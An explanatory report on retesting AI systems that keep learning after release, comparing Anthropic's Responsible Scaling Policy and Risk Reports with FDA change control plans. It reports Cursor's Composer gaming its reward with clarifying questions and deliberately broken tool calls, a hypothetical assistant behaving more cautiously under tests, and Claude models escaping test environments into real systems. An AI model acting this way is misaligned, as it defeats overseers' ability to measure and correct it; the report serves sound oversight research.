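# Repeated safety testing of AI systems that keep learning after release

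## Why a test at release stops describing a system that keeps learning

Repeated safety testing means testing an AI system again after its release to find out whether it has become more dangerous or less well behaved since its developer first tested it. It matters most for systems that change as people use them. Many products built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which produce text, computer code or commands) now keep notes on earlier work and write themselves instructions for later work. In a few, the developer also adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to what users do. As a result, the system a customer uses in June may behave differently from the one the developer tested in January, even though nobody decided that it should.

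Dangerous-capability tests carry the highest stakes of the tests that developers and government institutes run before a release. They measure whether a system could materially help somebody cause severe harm, for example through a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Good testers work hard at elicitation, which means drawing out a system's best performance, because a low score from a half-hearted test proves little.

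The base model is the trained model as the developer released it, and its weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. An instance is one running copy with its own history, usually belonging to one user. A tenant is an organisation whose staff share one separately adapted version. Adapted state is everything an instance has accumulated since release that changes its behaviour. It consists of memories, standing instructions, changed weights, and skills, which are written procedures that the system loads when a task needs them. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, feeds it prompts and runs the loop in which it works.

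### Train, freeze, test, release

Most developers of language models train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen model and then release it. Fazl Barez describes this order in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) and says people overlook the freeze. Because the weights are frozen, conversations with users don't change them. Developers do collect feedback and train new versions, but they do so separately from the running service and can test each version before anyone uses it. A government institute can therefore test a model and write a report on it before release. The developer then releases that same model, so the report remains valid until the next version.

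Testing at release relies on the assumption that the system tested is the one people use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) splits this into two assumptions, that the system behaves the same over time and that it behaves the same for every user. The paper represents a system's behaviour as a probability distribution over outputs, p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is an internal state that can include past conversations, memories and weights. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the distribution depends only on the input. In a system that learns, z differs from day to day and from customer to customer, so two people who type the same question are in effect using two different systems.

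Testers commonly examine versions of a system other than the one they intend to release, including versions without safety training and versions they have fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further for a purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that each such version represents one deliberate modification and does not resemble a system that has accumulated months of experience. The monitors that developers run on a live service have the same weakness, because developers tune them on the behaviour they saw before release.

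### Three levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning after release by where the system stores what it learns. With in-context learning, the system collects information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and loses it when the session ends. Every mainstream chatbot does this. The windows have grown very large. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. That is enough for several long novels' worth of a user's own material.

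Storage-based learning leaves the weights unchanged but outlives the session, because the system writes to an external store and reads from it later. Products with this kind of learning are in wide use, and business agents (programs in which a language model carries out many-step tasks with tools) increasingly depend on it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes memory for hosted agents, offered as a public beta, and a scheduled process called dreaming, offered as a research preview. Dreaming goes through past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites the memories. The customer decides whether the rewritten memories take effect automatically or wait for a person's review. Dreaming also pools lessons across a team's agents, so what one employee's agent learns can affect how a colleague's agent behaves. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), written by the system's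 builders, describes the memory system IBM has put into its CUGA agent and its watsonx Orchestrate platform.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that an agent can learn from the feedback it produces in its ordinary work, without special training data and while its weights stay frozen. Lessons can also spread further than anyone intended. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which is about coding agents that revise their own stored skills, gives the example of a repair rule that an agent derives from one family of bugs and that a shared memory later puts into its prompts for an unrelated family.

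Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, mainly its weights. At the end of 2026 it was still mostly confined to research. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated October, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the parameters of deployed models typically stay fixed. The more striking experiments are small. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covered one from November in which a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The gains never accumulated, because every session began from the original weights.

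Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is the clearest commercial exception. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company retrains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on records of which suggestions people accept. The company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions and penalises others. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and gathering data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours.

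Whether this counts as continual learning is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation, but a release every five hours is a borderline case. Other firms are moving towards continual learning. Trajectory, a start-up that raised $45 million in November, retrains open models on feedback from its customers' own products, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, and two companies that sell AI to lawyers and financial analysts already use it. Noeri raised $110 million the same month, according to Wheatley's (2026) *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems*. It plans to build systems that rewrite their own instructions and sometimes retrain a model, with a person approving the changes. However, Inc. Russia noted that the company had disclosed no results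 from customers.

### How CodeBot's test results expire

Barez illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes, and people start using it.

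Over the next six months, some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from these conversations and becomes better at exploitation, although nobody intended that. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them are honest, and many are just annoyed developers. If the updates reward user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Barez adds a more speculative case, in which CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously during tests than in daily use. None of these changes requires an attacker, but an attacker could cause them deliberately and faster.

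Testing CodeBot continuously would not solve this problem, because it might learn to pass the tests, since its weights also update on its exchanges with testers. Testers can avoid that by examining a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state that they can restore and run with learning switched off, but the snapshot starts to go out of date as soon as they take it.

In January 2026, Barez thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for the most capable models. Cursor's account of Composer, published in March, describes real cases of the kind of drift he had imagined. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues wrote that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not caught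 this through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty because the engineers were discarding such examples from the training data.

Barez excludes stored memory from his argument, reasoning that an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The contrast is partly fair, but Chen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that deletion is so simple. An agent may condense a remembered document into a general rule and then build that rule into a workflow, which remains after the document is deleted. They found little evidence in the literature on how to repair these derived rules and workflows. They also cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe in web-based and robotic settings.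 Storage-based learning is the kind already widely sold, so a reassessment scheme that ignored it would miss most of what is changing now.

### Capability and propensity

CodeBot's growing skill at exploitation is a change in capability, which is what a system can do when someone elicits its best performance. Its growing readiness to comply is a change in propensity, which is what a system tends to do under given conditions, such as how often it refuses, how honest it is, and how readily it acts without asking.

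Training can directly target a model's propensity to act, as it did with Cursor's Tab model. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so suggesting is better than staying silent only when p is above 25%. Different reward values would make the model interrupt more or less often, whatever its skill at writing code. The version Cursor trained with a more elaborate reward made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

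Either kind of change can affect behaviour beyond the area where it began. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite examples from ordinary one-off training. Fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave broadly, and including computer code in training data improved reasoning in plain language. They argue that gradual, cumulative learning gives such effects more opportunity to occur, but researchers have mostly not tested whether learning during use produces the same effects at the same strength.

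The distinction also determines how much of CodeBot's decay a release test can anticipate. Suppose testers find that a version without safety training, which refuses nothing, still cannot write a working exploit. The later erosion of CodeBot's refusals then does not make that harm possible, as long as its ability stays the same. The test gives no such assurance if its ability grows, and the testers can only hope that their elicitation left a large enough margin.

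Stored memory may reduce that margin. The IBM team read hundreds of records of agents at work and concluded in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that failures rarely came from missing knowledge. An agent would call the right programming interface but page through the results wrongly, or look in the user's contacts but pick the wrong person. Stored lessons correct such mistakes by bringing out ability the weights already hold, which is what elicitation is meant to do before a release. The team studied everyday chores in simulated apps, so applying this to cyber attacks is a guess, though a reasonable one. Sellers of memory advertise large gains. Harvey, a legal AI company, saw completion rates rise about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests, according to Anthropic, and a customer in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* claims 97% fewer first-pass errors. These are marketing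 figures without published methods, but if they are even partly right, we should expect the adapted system to score differently from the one the developer tested.

An instance can also become more dangerous without learning anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and permissions, which they call affordances, separately from capability and propensity. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that OpenAI began letting users connect several of their computers to one always-on assistant in November. Connecting a second computer lets the assistant do more, even if its memories stay the same.

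### Five choices in any scheme for testing again

Anyone who sets out to reassess a changing system has to decide five things.

- **What to test.** The base model alone is the easy object. An instance with its full adapted state is the realistic one, and testing it takes a snapshot.
- **When.** The tester can follow a calendar or wait for a trigger, a stated event or measured change that obliges someone to test again. Barez's suggested limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state is a trigger of this sort.
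- **How many instances.** Coverage is the share of adapted instances, and of the ways they could change, that a scheme examines.
- **Which tests.** A short automated check of refusals costs little and measures a propensity. Experts probing for help with a biological weapon measure a capability, and their time is scarce.
- **What follows from a bad result.** The operator might delete memories, return to an earlier snapshot, pause the learning or withdraw the product. If nobody has agreed on this beforehand, the test is only a record.

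Cursor's routine for Composer answers all five. Its engineers test each new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), and a single test covers every user of that version because they all share it. They use Cursor's own test suites, which look for losses of quality, and release the checkpoint only if the results are good. Jackson and colleagues mention no dangerous-capability test among the suites. They also write that they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each of those would need its own test.

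Suppose a company hosts a coding agent for 100,000 customers (an invented round number), with one instance per customer. All the instances run on the same base model with frozen weights, but each has its own memory store, which starts empty and which the agent updates after each day's work. Nothing passes from one customer's store to another's. The company tested the agent once, before release, with an empty store.

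After one day of work there can be 100,000 different adapted states, and the company has tested none of them. Running a one-hour automated test on every instance after every daily update would take 100,000 test-hours a day, or about 4,170 tests running at all times. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test after each step of adaptation, but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They propose rehearsing whole histories of use in a sandbox instead. If the company examined 100 instances every three months, each round would cover 0.1% of them, at one moment in their history. If the stores of one customer in a thousand had grown in a way that would make the agent fail a dangerous-capability test, 100 of the 100,000 instances would fail it.

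A new base model changes all 100,000 instances on the same day. The company can again test it once with an empty store, but that test doesn't cover how the new model behaves with a year of notes the old model wrote. The IBM team concluded that the right amount of memory depends on the model, so a store that suited the old model may well affect the new one differently.

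## Risk reviews on a calendar: Anthropic's policy and its 2026 reports

The simplest way to decide when to retest an AI system is to set a fixed interval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used one since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times and changed its retesting rule considerably.

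### Effective compute and elapsed months

The first version of the policy set a three-month interval between rounds of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes that it had finished its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts, and repeating such tests more often would not make them more informative.

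Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers first assessed whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither condition held, Anthropic did no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered it.

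Effective compute grows by a factor of K when a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times as much training computation. The gain can come from more chips or better algorithms, so a developer that doubles both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms gets a factor of 4, which was enough to require a full assessment. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and acknowledged that how to measure it was still an open research question.

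Effective compute does not capture what a system learns in use. It compares pretrained models, so an agent with a year of useful notes has the same effective compute as on the day of its release. The six-month condition came closer, because it counted better prompting and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time only because it had no way to measure the gains themselves. Still, the condition required the company to reassess a model whose weights had not changed, on the reasonable assumption that other people would have found ways to get more out of it.

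Version 2.2 also left a safety margin for changes after release. Testers had to allow for the possibility that a customer would fine-tune the model, or a thief would steal and improve it, in the months after the test. They also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic conceded that these effects were very hard to estimate. If testers could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, the company promised to act as though the model had crossed it and to strengthen its safeguards.

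### The rule since February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Effective compute and accumulated elicitation no longer determine when Anthropic must reassess its models. The company now publishes a Risk Report that considers its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining danger together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July text, sets the interval at "every 3-6 months". Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly deployed model, and internal models if Anthropic has determined that their risks could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report.

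Risk Reports do not follow the release schedule. For each new model Anthropic publishes a system card, which sets out the tests it ran on that model before release. Two events oblige it to publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated AI research, that "significantly exceed those of all models for which we have publicly analyzed such risks". It then has 30 days to publish.

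In April, under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic compared a new public model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. Since a revision in May, it can use models covered in any public analysis, including a system card. This avoids duplicate writing, but it also raises the baseline with every system card, so a run of modest releases could add up to a large change without any single release being significantly more capable than the one before. The old fourfold rule avoided this problem because it measured growth from the last model that had gone through the full assessment.

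For systems that learn after release, the bigger limitation is that both triggers depend on Anthropic deploying a model and judging it to be a large step up. Anthropic can give its hosted agents a memory, or a scheduled process that rewrites that memory, without deploying a new model. A customer's agent can also accumulate a year of lessons without anyone deploying anything. Neither change prompts an extra analysis, however much it affects what the agent can do.

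OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers for testing and later replaced them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version instead lists occasions that call for testing. One is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier report on the model no longer reasonably applies as a result. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a round of tests at every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 the company replaced these figures with a general intention to test regularly and with alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next round. OpenAI's wording is the most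 useful of these for systems that change in use, since it could apply to a memory feature added to an unchanged model, though someone at OpenAI would still have to decide that the old report no longer applied.

### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* under the new policy in February 2026. The report rated two risks as very low but not negligible: sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated AI research as very low, and the risk from help with novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

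The second report followed on 14 August, close to the end of the permitted interval, with a coverage date of 15 July. In it, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February through known kinds of weapons, which it had published as very low and now thinks was low. It also raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

The correction for February came from a safeguard failure. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations with a model and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. About 50,000 people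 had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

The cause was a software flag, intended for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no logs for the usual review. After learning of the gap, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent during those eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or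 a harmful purpose.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. That conclusion depends on how well one model, Sonnet 5, could spot harmful biology in 133 million exchanges, and The Next Web does not report how many harmful transcripts the model might have missed. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

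Anthropic changed its rating because it learned that a protection it had assumed was running everywhere was off for 50,000 people, not because any model had become better at biology. The February report had left out the feedback platforms, so Anthropic could have repeated every capability test that month and still published the wrong rating.

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating for a different reason. Claude models had broken out of the intended bounds of cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic said these incidents made it less certain, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. Anthropic had also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft with access to internal messages and documents. The published review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company". The August change from very low to low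 therefore reflects a judgement on which senior people disagreed, not a measured increase.

### What happens between the dates

Some of the most important discoveries of 2026 came outside the scheduled risk reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started going through its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own and eight days after the coverage date of the August report.

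In another case from April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within hours of the tip. The August report usefully disclosed the incident, but readers relying on the February report would not have known about it for four months.

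The reports also fall behind new models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of the February report and noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The report therefore didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had by April. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The same thing happened in July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between the second report's coverage date and its publication.

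The 30-day allowance makes the lag longer. Anthropic introduced it on 8 July, saying it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and did not want to work in last-minute changes. The August report used all 30 days. If the third report takes the full six months, it is due in mid-February 2027, and just before it appears the newest complete account of Anthropic's risks will be seven months old. A pilot report had a similar delay. Anthropic (2025) described the risk as of early summer and relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic finished the draft for its reviewers.

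In seven months, a hosted agent that rewrites its memory every night would do so about 210 times. Cursor's coding agent Composer, which can get new weights every five hours, could go through about a thousand versions. Neither would necessarily become dangerous, but reviews twice a year would cover at most one or two of those states.

Anthropic monitors internal use of its systems between reports, according to Mowshowitz's summary. One monitor reads only what the model writes and, for most internal users, covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds. A second monitor also reads the prompts, but covers only a quarter of the exchanges in the most common coding scaffolds where the model might take a consequential action. Anthropic samples other traffic at 5% or less, and staff review about 50 flagged records each week. The monitors look for deception, sabotage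 and attempts to avoid observation, so they might well detect an agent that had become more willing to misbehave. They are much less suited to detecting that an agent had slowly become better at finding software vulnerabilities, because they have nothing to flag when an agent does its assigned work competently.

### New judgements, mostly on old tests

The policy requires a Risk Report to include capability and alignment evaluations for every model it covers, but it does not require Anthropic to run new ones. The February report drew heavily on the system cards, so its evidence about capabilities came largely from tests Anthropic had run before release. The policy also allows the company to analyse similar models together.

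The August report did contain new measurements. Anthropic used CoBench, an internal benchmark of research problems its staff had already solved, to measure how often a model could diagnose the root cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would reach 85%. But Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release. The review before its internal deployment was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied on evidence from earlier checkpoints.

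These scores are all for models. The policy doesn't require testing an instance together with what it has accumulated from one customer's work. In the earlier example of 100,000 hosted agents, a Risk Report would cover the base model and none of the 100,000 memory stores. Anthropic could add a sample of them without changing the policy, which allows other evidence that bears on risk. The old six-month rule didn't require such tests either, but its tests had to account for better scaffolds, so the newer policy is somewhat less demanding on this point.

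Repeating the tests would help only if they could still detect a change. Anthropic wrote in August that its clearest evaluations of research ability had saturated, meaning models already score too high for further gains to show. The Mythos 5 review added that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen the questions may score higher than its ability warrants. Changes in score are then hard to interpret, even when the tests run on schedule.

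The threshold for novel weapons also changed. In April a model would have crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons whose destructive power far exceeded that of past catastrophes. Since May it has to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. In August it judged that its models might give relevant threat actors significant help but did not meet the new definition. The two definitions differ in other ways, so the models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold. But readers can't directly compare the February and August findings on this threshold, which is one of the main things a regular review ought to allow.

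### Is flexible timing a good idea?

Anthropic's best argument for flexibility comes from its own experience with the stricter rule. It wrote in the changelog that the three-month interval led teams to keep running evaluations when they should have been making them more comprehensive and improving their methods. This is plausible, since a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability gives false comfort, which makes it worse than a late one. Effective compute was also a problem as a trigger, because nobody can measure it reliably, which leaves the decision to judgement anyway. A report that covers safeguards can also reveal problems that a model test cannot, as the classifier gap showed.

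The argument for a longer interval is weaker for quick, simple tests. An automated check of whether a safeguard is switched on for every group of users doesn't require a biologist, and Anthropic could run one daily. The same is true of a short test of refusals. Anthropic lengthened its interval because of the demands of comprehensive assessments, which is not a reason to run every test less often.

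Critics worry more about who controls the interval than about its length. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that under the first version Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and objects that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. In his review of the August report, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way round it. He expects the developer to behave responsibly if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing the threshold. He complains that outsiders then have to rely on the company's judgement when it most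 wants to release something.

The 2026 record gives some support to both sides. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing eleven-month failure, lowered its stated confidence in a rating it had published, and printed criticisms of its report. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind, mainly because the company revealed so much that it didn't have to. METR's review suggests that the exercise also improves the reports. METR (2026) found that the February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's updated review, which took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, raised no further objection to how the company presented its evidence.

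On the other hand, Anthropic decides whether a new model is a significant step up, sets the thresholds, and can publish on any date within a three-month window. That may be tolerable for a frozen model, because a system card at least describes the product that people use. For an agent with a growing memory, the system card is out of date after the first day of work, and the date of the next Risk Report makes little difference unless somebody tests the agent in its current state.

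## Medical software that learns: changes and re-tests agreed in advance

Anthropic decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a fresh analysis. In the United States, makers of medical software can settle that question with a regulator before they sell the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software as a medical device, such as a program that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A manufacturer that wants to change such software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to submit a new application to the FDA first. In the second quarter of 2026, the median wait for a decision on a traditional 510(k), a standard type of application, was 170.5 days, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics.

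A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to the FDA, setting out which changes it expects to make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again and waiting for another review. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version, which has the same title, recommends the same three parts.

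The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow their authorised plans. Under the 2024 text, if a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### What goes into a plan

In a presentation on the draft guidance, the FDA said the description of modifications covers what a manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reasons for it and the expected performance. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, from once a year or less to continuously.

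The manufacturer must also state in the description whether a person decides on each change or the software makes it automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. The description must also cover whether every copy of the device gets the same change or copies adapt to a particular hospital or patient. For local adaptation, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify it.

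The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and the release of updates. The manufacturer sets the measures and pass marks in advance. It keeps the test data away from the software's developers. This data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. If the retrained software misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

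The manufacturer also compares each new version with the previous version and the original device. Suppose a program detects 90% of cases, and the plan allows each update to score up to two percentage points lower than the version before it. After five updates, the program could be down to 80% without failing a test. Comparing it with the original would reveal the decline. Anthropic's policy has no such fixed baseline.

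The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA reviews the whole plan once and does not intend to re-review changes that a manufacturer makes in line with it.

### Which changes need a new application

A change stays inside the plan if the plan lists it and the manufacturer carries it out as the protocol describes. Otherwise a significant change will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself. A plan can't be used to give a device a new intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 version includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide. Four of the hypothetical scenarios in the 2024 text show which changes the FDA considers inside or outside a plan.

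| Device | Inside the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Advertising a new ability to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones with adequate cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one disorder, at the sites where it applies | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
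| Feeding-tube software | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

A reference standard is the best available way of establishing a patient's true condition, such as the agreed reading of several specialists. The ventilator manufacturer planned a change but then couldn't test it against the reference standard it had promised. The FDA would want a new application, even though the change was on the list agreed in advance, because the manufacturer could no longer test it in the approved way.

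In the FDA's alarm software example, the manufacturer retrained the software to detect crises better and then noticed that it could also predict them, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, so it has to apply to the FDA. The example does not cover a manufacturer that notices a new ability and keeps quiet about it, or one that never notices.

### Fibresolve and the wider count

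Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), has been updated in this way. The FDA authorised the software and its change plan at the same time, through the De Novo route for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan in older terms, calling the permitted types of change "pre-specifications" and the methods an "algorithm change protocol".

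The developers retrained and tuned the software, then tested it on a locked set of cases. No patient appeared in more than one of the three data sets. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). Because these targets were fixed, small losses over successive updates could not lower them. In subgroups of patients, the new version could be worse than the previous one only by up to a set margin. This rule protects less against a slow decline, because small losses can add up over many updates.

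Fibresolve is locked, meaning it doesn't learn from patient data between updates. One round of testing therefore covers every copy of a version, as with Cursor's Composer.

Most AI-enabled medical devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found similarly low take-up for 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Innolitics counted twelve authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 that referred to a plan. In total, the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*,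 and its own list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*.

These counts don't separate devices that learn continuously from those locked between updates, but they give a rough upper limit on the first group. A device without a plan can't lawfully keep learning in ways that significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, because each such change would need its own application. At most 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 could therefore learn this way under their authorisations. The real number is probably much smaller, since a device can have a plan and still be locked, as Fibresolve is. In all six of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes the changes and no device updates itself.

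The low take-up may partly reflect timing, since the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. But a plan also takes work at the start and is useful only if the manufacturer can predict what it will want to change. If many makers of single-purpose devices can't do that, or don't think it worth the effort, developers of general-purpose systems are unlikely to find it easier.

### The European rule

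The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. Article 43 will require the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

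Learning by itself therefore does not trigger a new assessment, but an unplanned change does if it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The exemption covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", so a provider would presumably have to predict how learning will change performance, not just state that the system will learn. The FDA asks for something similar in a description of modifications.

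### Testing while the device learns

In *Continual learning in medical devices* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2021), Kerstin Vokinger, Stefan Feuerriegel and Aaron Kesselheim argued that regulators should have devices monitored after approval and given standardised tests while they are learning. This account of their argument comes from a summary by Pacchiardi and colleagues.

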